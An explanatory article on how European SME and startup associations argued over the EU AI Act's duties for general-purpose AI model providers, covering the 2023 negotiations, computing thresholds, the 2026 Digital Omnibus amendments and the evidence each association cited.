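# European SME and startup associations and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

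## How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act, and what small firms had at stake

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last in August 2028. Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for others, such as sorting job applications, and leaves most alone. One chapter instead regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline from its research service, lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples.

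The first draft of the law, in 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose AI. The chapter emerged from negotiations that ran until December 2023, and associations representing small technology firms asked for opposite things. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a Brussels federation of national and regional associations of small digital companies, wanted binding duties on the largest developers of models. (EU law defines an SME, or small or medium-sized enterprise, as a company with fewer than 250 staff and finances below set limits.) Allied for Startups, a Brussels-based network of startup associations, opposed such duties. France Digitale, which brings together French startups and their investors, joined other startup groups in seeking lighter rules.

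### The chain from model to product

Far more companies build on general-purpose models than train them. *Byte by byte*, a critical report on technology lobbying that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published during the final negotiations, cites the high cost of training as a barrier that limits the field to a few companies. A model provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the market. A downstream company builds or uses a product based on someone else's model. Most small firms with an interest in the Act are downstream companies.

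A small firm might sell a recruitment tool built on a model it rents from a large provider. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, so the tool is a high-risk system and falls under the Act's strict product requirements. The firm has to manage risks, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the product meets the legal requirements (called a third-party conformity assessment when an independent body does it). But the firm did not choose the model's training data and usually cannot inspect it. If the tool ranks women's applications lower, the firm may be unable to find out why, but it still has to answer to the regulator.

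In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, the lawyer Teichmann (2026) sorts those downstream of the model provider into three groups: fine-tuners, who train an existing model further; integrators, who put it into a product; and deployers, who use the product at work. He proposes four tests for dividing legal duties among them and the provider: who controls the relevant choice, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who has the capability to act. For example, the provider controls training data and built-in safeguards, but a hospital, not the provider, can make sure that a doctor stays in the loop. Teichmann concludes that those who train models should bear duties of transparency and safety, and that those who adapt or use them should manage the risks of the particular setting.

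Small firms stood at different points in this chain. A duty on model providers gives the recruitment firm information that it needs and could hardly get by negotiating, but a startup that trains its own model bears the cost of complying. The best-known European startup of this kind was Mistral, which launched in May 2023 and soon raised €105 million. Associations that each represented real small firms could therefore make opposite demands.

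### From the 2021 proposal to the December 2023 deal

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models as such. Under that text, the recruitment firm would have carried the product duties alone.

France held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, in the first half of 2022. Its draft of May 2022 shifted some of the burden to providers of general-purpose systems, who would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements themselves if their systems could end up in high-risk uses. The Council's common position of 6 December 2022 still applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the delay to intense pressure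 from large technology companies. Downstream companies had been promised help from model providers but could not know what it would include.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before, and Parliament worked on its position amid the excitement. In March 2023 the two members in charge of the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to class as high-risk any system that could produce complex text without human oversight. The German conservative Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities that carried no risk. The position Parliament adopted in June 2023 was narrower. It set duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models, in a new Article 28b, but did not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. Providers of foundation models would have to show the authorities that they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to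 health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that a machine had made the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

The law then went into trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final text. By October 2023 the talks were moving towards a tiered approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, presented the approach to the other governments, and the Union's three largest economies opposed it.

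On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing any rules for foundation models in the text of the law. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems and not in the technology itself. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Model providers would publish technical data sheets describing the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches of the code.

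For France this was a reversal, since its own presidency had moved duties up the supply chain eighteen months earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory connects the change to French hopes for Mistral. The paper's data sheets would have given downstream firms like the recruitment company part of what they need. But the paper included no penalty for a supplier's first failure to deliver them, and a small customer has little other leverage over a large supplier. Parliament insisted on rules in the text itself. Three days before the paper appeared, Benifei had suggested leaving the matter to later implementing acts as a possible solution, but he added that this was not the outcome he wanted.

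The negotiators met on 6 December and reached a deal on the night of 8–9 December 2023. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, the deal set transparency obligations for all foundation models before they reach the market, and a stricter regime for "high impact" models that may pose systemic risks. A new AI Office inside the Commission would oversee the models with advice from a panel of independent scientists. The deal kept the tiers and the idea of a code, but gave the code a much weaker role than the three governments had wanted. The law itself now contained the duties, and a code could only help companies show that they met them.

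### What the law requires of model providers

The final text speaks of general-purpose AI models and dropped the older term. According to the consolidated version in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
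- give companies that want to build the model into their systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the means to detect and respect a rightholder's opt-out;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

The duty to inform downstream companies matters most to small firms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines says the information must cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture, its input and output formats, instructions for integration, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. Providers must supply it without waiting for a request. The duty does not override protections for trade secrets and intellectual property, which leaves room for argument over how much a customer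 gets to see. Teichmann argues that the arrangement also depends on the quality of the model provider's documentation.

Article 53 has no exemption for small providers, but it does have one for open-source models. A provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces), architecture and usage information. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The Commission interprets the exemption as excluding providers that charge for the model.

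The open-source exemption also does not apply to a model with systemic risk, the Act's upper tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its training has taken a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used here to measure computing. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model lacks such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

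artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four further duties for providers in the upper tier. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate Union-level systemic risks, report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties do not apply to a company that only builds a product on such a model.

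Small firms that fine-tune large models had the most reason to worry, because adapting a model might make them model providers themselves. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, that means more than 2 × 10^24, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. The guidelines also set a rough minimum of 10^23 training operations for a model to count as general-purpose, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

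This is reassuring for small firms but not quite certain, because the guidelines do not bind the courts. Teichmann, writing in June 2026, still considers the line between adapting a model and providing a new one unclear, and suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether the company has put it to a high-risk use. Under such a test, some firms that are exempt under the computing test could count as providers.

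### The rules in force, and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine model providers until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The main tool for compliance is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following it, and those that don't must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, because only companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply. According to the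 European Parliament timeline, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

By then the EU had already amended the Act. The Commission had proposed the changes in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, arguing that technical standards and national authorities for high-risk systems were running late and that the delay would raise companies' costs. It wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and to extend some SME privileges to slightly larger companies. It estimated possible savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million.

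Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. According to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, the two institutions replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

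It left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the computing threshold as they were. Some of its smaller changes affect the balance between model providers and downstream companies. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act and now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office gained sole supervision of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, while a small firm that builds on another company's model generally stays under its national authority. All SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, not just the very smallest firms, may now use a simplified version of the quality management system required for high-risk products.

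The amending law also introduced fines for breaching Article 25(2) and (4), which require the original provider of an AI system and the suppliers of its components to give information and help to the company that turns them into a high-risk product. The recruitment firm has until December 2027 to meet its own obligations, sixteen months after the Commission gained the power to fine the provider of the model it depends on.

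## European DIGITAL SME Alliance: binding duties for the largest model providers

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance has argued since 2022 that companies like the recruitment firm cannot meet the Act's product duties alone. Its main public voices on the AI Act are Sebastiano Toffaletti, the secretary general, and Oliver Grün, who was president during the 2023 negotiations and still held the post in November 2025. The alliance says in its *DIGITAL SME Manifesto 2030* (2024) that it represents over 45,000 small digital companies across 30 national and regional associations. Far fewer took part in its work on AI. Its AI focus group had a little over 150 members in 2021, and 60 companies and business associations signed its open letter on the Act in 2022.

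In October 2021, when the alliance published the position paper that it summarises in *European AI Act*, it was more concerned about expensive conformity assessments and large companies' dominance of standards bodies than about general-purpose models. It also asked whether a person who makes an algorithm publicly available would count as its developer and be held responsible for it. It feared then that the law would reach too far up the supply chain, but a year later it wanted the law to reach further up to cover a different kind of supplier, large companies that sell access to their models.

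### The 2022 argument, and a ten-person firm

The alliance made its case on 5 October 2022 in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, while governments in the Council were still arguing over whether general-purpose AI belonged in the law. Small firms that cannot train cutting-edge models use large ones through an application programming interface (API), a usually paid connection that lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. A handful of providers may therefore supply hundreds of smaller companies. If the law placed all the duties on those companies, compliance would be very costly at best, and at worst impossible, because some duties concern things only the provider can see. The alliance proposed that providers of cutting-edge systems should make them conform to European requirements "as much as possible" before selling them.

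"Balancing obligations" was also the sixth of seven demands in its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators* that month. The others included guidance for small firms, lower fines, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing a system before selling it). The alliance complained on the letter's campaign page, *Future Technologies & Artificial Intelligence*, that some amendments to the draft pushed responsibility from large developers onto smaller providers and users.

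The October argument referred to five articles of the draft. Suppose the recruitment firm has ten employees, and its tool sends each CV to another company's model, which returns a score.

- Risk management (Article 9): the firm can list the ways its tool might harm applicants, such as marking down people with career gaps, and test for them. It cannot find out what the provider did to reduce such biases in the model.
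- Data (Article 10): training data has to be relevant and representative, and someone has to examine it for bias. The firm has never seen the model's training data.
- Technical documentation (Article 11): the firm can describe its own software and the instructions it sends to the model, but not how the provider built the model.
- Accuracy and robustness (Article 15): the firm can compare the tool's scores with those of experienced recruiters. Its results may no longer hold after the provider updates the model.
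- Quality management (Article 17): the firm can write procedures for its own work but cannot inspect the provider's.

So "impossible" is accurate for the training data and part of the documentation. It is too strong for the rest, since the firm can do much of the work itself, but the firm has to trust the developer about the model's quality. The alliance raised this too, warning that small firms would depend entirely on the good faith of model developers.

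The enacted law still holds the firm to all five articles, but the provider must now give it information that helps with three of them. Details about the training data help with Articles 10 and 11, and details about the model's uses and limitations help with Article 9. The Code of Practice includes a standard form for model documentation, which is meant to simplify the transparency duties, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Receives Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

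The firm gets less help with Articles 15 and 17. The provider must show its test and evaluation results to the authorities on request, but the Act does not list them among the things customers must receive. The firm could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without these results. Article 25(4) also requires the firm and its supplier to specify the help the firm needs in a written agreement, but a ten-person company will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

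### Do duties on providers relieve the firms downstream?

The alliance said that upstream duties would lower small firms' costs, but it did not estimate the savings. The compliance costs themselves are uncertain. *The AI Act: help or hindrance for SMEs?*, a study on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, estimated them for one hypothetical SME at about €4 million when it scaled costs to the market value of the AI, and at €301,200 when it added up the costs of software development and compliance work. Help from publicly supported innovation hubs and testing facilities reduced the lower estimate to €229,444. None of the study's four scenarios covered savings from duties on model providers.

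There is also a limit to what a provider can check in advance. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, told Perrigo (2023) that large language models have no inherent use case and that even the people who create them do not know everything they can do. Her comments appeared in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, an April 2023 TIME article. More than 50 institutions and AI experts had signed a letter against exempting general-purpose AI, and supporters of regulation argued, as the alliance had, that only the developers know how the models are trained. Google had told the Commission that such systems are "purpose neutral" and not high-risk in themselves.

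Toner's point means that no provider can certify a model as fit for ranking job applicants in general, because the result also depends on the firm's instructions, the vacancy and the CVs. That does not rule out duties for providers, but the recruitment firm would have to test its own tool even if the provider had done everything the alliance asked. A provider that wants to avoid trouble can also exclude hiring from its acceptable uses, which would make it clear to the firm that it cannot use the model but leave it without a supplier.

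### The December 2023 proposal

The alliance returned to the subject in the days before the negotiating session of 6 December 2023 with *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, a response to the French, German and Italian paper on self-regulation. It agreed with deregulating models from startups and medium-sized companies, but wanted binding rules for large, dominant providers. It said these providers would otherwise shift responsibility for compliance to downstream users, especially SMEs.

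Under the alliance's proposal, providers of very large models would have to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. To define "very large", it suggested three complementary thresholds: computing power, number of end users and number of business users. It took this approach from the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. The alliance gave no figures and did not say whether a model would have to pass one threshold or all three. It also asked for a precise definition of high-risk uses, citing an estimate that up to 58% of AI systems could fall under the original definition.

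Grün stated the position more sceptically, saying that the law should essentially regulate applications according to risk and that the underlying models "should also only be regulated if they dominate the market". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance later described its advocacy on its website as being for "the strict regulation of AI foundation models", without mentioning the condition about market dominance.

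The demand was stricter than the one from October 2022 but covered fewer companies. The earlier text applied to any provider of a cutting-edge general-purpose system and required conformity only "as much as possible". The later one exempted smaller providers and required an independent check of the largest. The market had changed in between. In 2022 the alliance wrote that the handful of companies developing general-purpose AI were not based in Europe, so duties on them would not burden any European firm. By December 2023 Mistral had existed for seven months, and the alliance added that regulation must not hinder new European foundation models.

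Negotiators reached a deal within days. The final Act includes some of what the alliance had asked for, most visibly in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for deciding whether a model below the computing threshold belongs in the systemic-risk tier.

| | Alliance, December 2023 | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Third-party conformity assessment of very large models | No such requirement; providers in the upper tier must evaluate their own models |
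| Smaller model providers | Deregulation | Basic duties apply whatever the provider's size; a recital asks for simpler ways for SMEs to comply |
| Computing power | A threshold, no figure | Upper tier presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Business users | A threshold, no figure | High impact on the market presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| End users | A threshold, no figure | The number of registered end users counts, with no figure |

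Under the Act, reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically move a model into the upper tier, as it would if the number were a threshold. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) explains that the Commission takes the number into account when it considers designating a model, which it can do on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII also covers matters that the alliance had not raised, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and benchmark performance.

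The third-party assessment was the most demanding part of the proposal, and the final Act does not include it. It would have put very large models under a stricter check than the recruitment firm's own product, because the Act lets makers of hiring tools do their own conformity assessment.

The overlap on users and computing power is not evidence that the alliance influenced the text. Negotiators had been discussing a tiered approach since October, and a *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023) already referred to "GPAI at scale" in November. A common model, the DMA, also explains much of the resemblance. It uses a figure of 10,000 business users to identify gatekeepers, so anyone who borrowed from it would have arrived at something similar.

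### Is market dominance a good measure of risk?

One reason to link duties to size is that a fault in a model that supports thousands of products can appear in all of them. Another is that a small customer has little power to demand information from a very large supplier. The DMA rests on a related idea. The paper *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) contrasts the DMA with EU competition law, which has not treated size itself as a problem, and proposes assessing the gatekeeper obligations to make sure they cover generative AI.

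But a biased model that ranks a job applicant too low does the same harm whatever the size of its provider. A little-used model can also be dangerous if it is capable enough, for instance at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The computing threshold would catch some such models, but Grün's condition of market dominance would not.

The alliance's proposal also had a drawback for its own members. If only dominant providers had duties, the recruitment firm would get an independently assessed model from a large American company, but not necessarily from a European startup. The firm's own obligations would be the same either way, so the American model would often be the safer choice, which would work against the digital sovereignty the alliance wanted. The Act partly avoids this problem because its duty to inform customers applies regardless of the provider's size.

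User numbers also don't measure dominance very well. The *HLG joint paper on AI* (2026) points out that the DMA can cover gatekeepers that are not dominant under competition law. A model provider with 10,000 business customers may still face strong competitors. In *The digital chessboard*, the alliance argues that the DMA's thresholds were written for consumer platforms and therefore miss dominant providers of cloud services to businesses. Access to a model through an API is also a service to businesses. Millions of people may use the resulting products without registering with the model provider, so a count of its end users could miss them.

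The alliance has since also pursued the question of market power through competition law, where it fits better. According to a paper summarised on its website, generative AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power, specialised skills and digital platforms, and high costs often mean that only the largest companies have access to them. The paper calls on the EU to investigate AI partnerships and to designate AI-related gatekeepers under the DMA. Some in Parliament share the concern. In March 2026 its internal market committee voted 33 to 2, with 11 abstentions, to adopt a draft resolution urging the Commission to address the challenges that generative AI and cloud infrastructure pose for the DMA, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs point to "new challenges" posed by generative AI and cloud computing*.

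### From model rules to deadlines

Once the Act was law, the alliance turned mainly to how the EU was implementing it. In a joint letter with other European technology companies, it complained that discussions on secondary legislation were moving too fast for small firms to contribute, which favoured large ones. The signatories wanted more transparency about who had contributed what. They also asked that the Act not burden European companies more than their international competitors.

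The alliance appears to have taken no public position of its own on the Code of Practice, although *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) notes that the drafting caused heated discussions. It did not sign the joint statement in which Allied for Startups and 12 other organisations called the draft burdensome. Its apparent silence is striking because it had wanted binding duties on model providers, and the Code made those duties specific.

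The Alliance's largest campaign of 2025 concerned the duties of its own members. On 22 October it published a report on delays in implementing the Act, which MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025) summarised the next day. Toffaletti concluded in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that enforcement needed to be delayed. European standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 technical standards that companies needed, and nearly half would not be ready when the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026. Only eight member states had clearly designated their market supervision authorities. By May 2025 only Spain had a sandbox ready, and Spain had not yet fully tested it.

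Toffaletti proposed that enforcement of the high-risk rules against SMEs begin no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were in operation. *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter that the alliance opened for signature, asked for a delay until August 2027 at the earliest, with the same six-month condition. This delay would have applied to companies of every size, though with "particular consideration for SMEs". Neither proposal set a final date, so a single late standard could have postponed the rules indefinitely.

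Neither text asked to delay the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August. In July 2025 a group of European chief executives had asked for a pause on both those rules and the high-risk rules, according to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). Toffaletti mentioned large model providers only to say that their compliance departments could absorb the burden. The alliance's position was therefore consistent with what it had argued in 2022. If the model rules apply first, the recruitment firm can collect information from its supplier before it has to prove anything itself.

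When the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the alliance welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules, the plan for an EU-level sandbox and the removal of companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff. In its statement, *Digital Omnibus*, it called the changes "small but meaningful steps" but did not comment on the rules for general-purpose models. Most of the statement concerned Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The alliance asked for public procurement to favour European suppliers and for public digital infrastructure to be under European control. Grün had told a Franco-German summit the day before that Europe must build technology as well as regulate it.

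The Commission's flexible start date resembled the one Toffaletti had asked for, falling six or twelve months after standards and other compliance tools became available. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports that Parliament's committees rejected it in March 2026 because they thought it created too much uncertainty. For hiring tools, it was replaced by a fixed date in December 2027. That is four months later than the earliest date in the alliance's letter, but the recruitment firm will have to comply then even if the standards aren't finished.

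## Allied for Startups and France Digitale: regulate uses and keep model rules light

Like DIGITAL SME, Allied for Startups and France Digitale started from the fact that most startups depend on other companies' models. DIGITAL SME concluded that the law should impose duties on the suppliers of those models. The two startup groups feared that startups would end up paying for such duties, and wanted the law to focus on how companies use AI.

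Allied for Startups is made up of associations, and in December 2023 it described itself as a worldwide network of more than 40 advocacy organisations. Inés Moreno-Alonso, its EU director, spoke for it during the final negotiations, and Serena Borbotti-Frison did so later. France Digitale has companies and venture capital funds as direct members. Its director general, Maya Noël, told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in April 2026 that it had more than 2,000 member companies, all headquartered in France or elsewhere in Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2026).

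### Allied for Startups hardens its position

In spring 2023, while Parliament was finishing its position, Allied for Startups published an open letter, *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups*. The network wrote that Parliament's provisional text seemed to take better account of startups than the Commission's proposal. It wanted sandboxes to be free, and a presumption of conformity for startups that left one with a compliant product. It also warned Parliament not to overregulate models, because many startups "heavily rely on these systems" to grow.

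By October 2023 the trilogues were moving towards tiered duties, and Allied for Startups had changed its tone. In a statement on 23 October, *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups*, the network said that regulating general-purpose AI and foundation models would itself harm startups because it would create legal uncertainty, raise barriers to growth and overlap with copyright law.

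The Act sorts AI by intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. The network therefore argued that rules for models would leave startups unable to tell whether a system counted as risky. The final law avoided this problem. The recruitment firm's tool is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, whatever model it uses. However, startups were unsure which companies counted as model providers. The Commission published its answer on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began to apply (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). It had also raised its main threshold since consulting on it in the spring, so a startup in the middle of training a model had good reason to complain.

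The network said that publishing a "detailed summary" of training data was unworkable and that the Copyright Directive already covered the area. The directive covers it only partly, because it lets rightholders opt out of having their works mined for data but does not require developers to disclose what they used, so rightholders can hardly check whether a developer respected the opt-out. The objection that a summary is unworkable is more convincing, since a small team that trained on a large collection of web pages may have no record of everything in it. The final Act eases this problem by requiring a summary rather than a list of works.

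The argument about growth is the strongest. A startup that trains its own model has to pay for documentation and a copyright policy out of a small revenue, and a startup that rents a model may pay through its supplier's prices. Suppose compliance costs a provider €500,000 a year. A provider with 10,000 business customers can recover that by charging each of them €50, but one with 50 customers would have to charge each €10,000 and would lose some of them to the larger provider. Startups that only use models would barely notice an extra €50, but they would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

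The network went further, saying the duties would "essentially create entry barriers". France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in its *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024) that barriers were already high because of the cost of chips, data and skilled staff. The basic documentation duties probably cost little by comparison, though they add to a startup's other costs.

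Moreno-Alonso responded to the deal on 10 December 2023, in Allied for Startups' *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023). She welcomed the common framework and the sandboxes, but said that the agreement "now favours rigid rules over innovation" and would raise costs for startups, which have fewer resources than established companies. Calling the requirements "last-minute" is only partly fair. Negotiators settled the wording late, but the Council's position had included duties for general-purpose AI for a year, and the network had been warning against them since the spring.

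By 2025, Allied for Startups had become more accepting of the Act. In its position on the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to speed up AI adoption, it asked for clearer rules on generative AI and no extra burdens on startups. It still thought uncertainty around foundation models could discourage innovation, but it now wanted the Act's approach to remain stable.

### Where the 45% figure comes from

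The October statement's main evidence was a December 2022 survey in which 45% of startups considered their AI system to be general-purpose, which would make them subject to the duties. If that was right, DIGITAL SME was wrong to think that such duties would fall on a handful of large companies.

The 45% figure comes from the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI. The survey covered 113 companies in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden and ran from mid-October to mid-November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The question on general-purpose AI had 112 respondents, so 45% is about 50 companies. The sample was not random, because national AI associations distributed the questionnaire. appliedAI also warned that it did not know how familiar the respondents were with the Act.

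The definition is a bigger problem than the sample. The questionnaire described a general-purpose system as one that performs "generally applicable functions such as image or speech recognition", pattern detection or translation, and that customers can use in different contexts. A company that sold the same transcription software to call centres and hospitals could truthfully describe it as general-purpose.

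This was a sensible question in autumn 2022, when governments in the Council were discussing duties for broadly defined general-purpose systems. The final Act has a narrower test, under which a model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) considers whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text, in addition to the minimum of 10^23 training operations. It allows exceptions in both directions, and its examples exclude several of the functions the questionnaire listed as typical.

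| Function in the survey's definition | Position under the July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Out if the model only transcribes, even with 10^24 training operations |
| Image recognition, pattern detection | Normally out, because the model generates neither language nor images |
| Audio generation | Out if the model only produces music, sound effects or speech from text |
| Video generation | In above 10^23 operations if it works from text, unless the model's abilities are narrow |
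| Question answering | In above 10^23 operations if the model has broad abilities |
| Translation | No example; probably out if the model does nothing else, like transcription |

appliedAI did not ask the 50 companies whether they had trained their own models or how much computing power they had used, so the exact number the Act would cover is unknown. appliedAI cites an estimate of 1,600 AI startups across Europe in 2019, and 45% of those would be 720 companies. By comparison, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the Commission's computing threshold, and another 126 that might exceed it. These counts are not limited to Europe or to startups, and one developer can have several models. The share of European AI startups that the Act would cover is therefore almost certainly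 far below 45%, and may be only a few per cent.

Smaller companies can reach the threshold too. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 70,000 hours to reach the threshold of 10^23 operations. At €2 to €3 an hour, this would cost €140,000 to €210,000, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. A startup with a few million euros from investors could afford it, so Allied for Startups was right that some small companies would have to comply.

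Till Klein, who co-wrote the survey, drew a milder conclusion from it. He called regulating general-purpose AI "a reasonable idea", since most large models came from outside the EU, but objected that the Commission's impact assessment had never considered such rules and that the proposed approach could have severe effects. The survey recommended that legislators consider the role of startups as providers. Allied for Startups repeated this recommendation in *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey*, but in October 2023 it used the 45% figure to argue against the rules themselves.

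### Companies that build on or adapt a model

Building its tool on a rented model does not make the recruitment firm a model provider, with one exception. A company counts as the model's provider if it builds the model into a product for the EU market even though the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use.

A firm that trains the model further becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so to pass the limit by retraining the whole model, a firm would need about a third as much data as the original developer used. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the firm would need about 5 trillion. A million CVs of 1,000 tokens each come to one billion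 tokens, or one five-thousandth of that amount.

The limit can be much lower if the supplier keeps its computing figure secret and the firm cannot estimate it. The Commission then uses a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. For a model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the substitute limit is about 3.3 × 10^22, one-sixtieth of the normal limit. A startup could reach it by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens, for example to improve the model's performance in a smaller European language, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Training on the recruitment firm's CVs would still take far fewer operations than the substitute limit.

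If the original model has systemic risk, a startup over the limit also takes on the upper tier's safety duties, which would be a serious burden for a small company. The Commission says few modifications currently meet the one-third test but expects that more may as companies use more computing power to adapt models.

### What France Digitale asked for

France Digitale's early position was less categorical than the October statement from Allied for Startups. On 13 March 2023, a group of startup and AI associations published *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023), a joint statement hosted by the Spanish association Adigital that lists two France Digitale managers as contacts. The group wanted a system to count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were high-risk. In the justice system, for instance, a search engine that finds past decisions for lawyers is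 far less risky than an assistant that suggests the length of a prison sentence.

The associations asked legislators not to add provisions for every application that attracted public attention, such as ChatGPT. They said the Commission's proposal already contained obligations for generative AI and that legislators should build on those. This meant accepting some rules, but not rules for model providers, since the existing obligations concerned AI systems and mainly required disclosure, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

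In June, after Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models, France Digitale joined other startup and AI groups in a second appeal, *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023). The groups welcomed the progress for startups and SMEs, and asked for a balance between protecting users and preserving startups' ability to compete. In March, France Digitale had opposed new, separate rules for models, but the evidence does not show that it rejected all duties on their providers.

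Another French association, Hub France IA, which has over 150 members and partners and had helped with the appliedAI survey, was more specific in its *Position paper sur l'orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023). It doubted that the developers of a model could foresee all its uses, especially if many people had contributed to it as open source. But it asked for duties scaled to the provider's situation, so that they would not weigh heavily on startups. This was closer to DIGITAL SME's later proposal than to the October statement, although Hub France IA did not ask for independent checks of the largest models.

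### Mistral AI and the French government

Mistral opposed Parliament's tiered approach. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, led its lobbying, according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on*. He said in October 2023 that the Act could "kill Mistral", depending on its final form. Insurance Journal (2024) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha lobbied their own governments.

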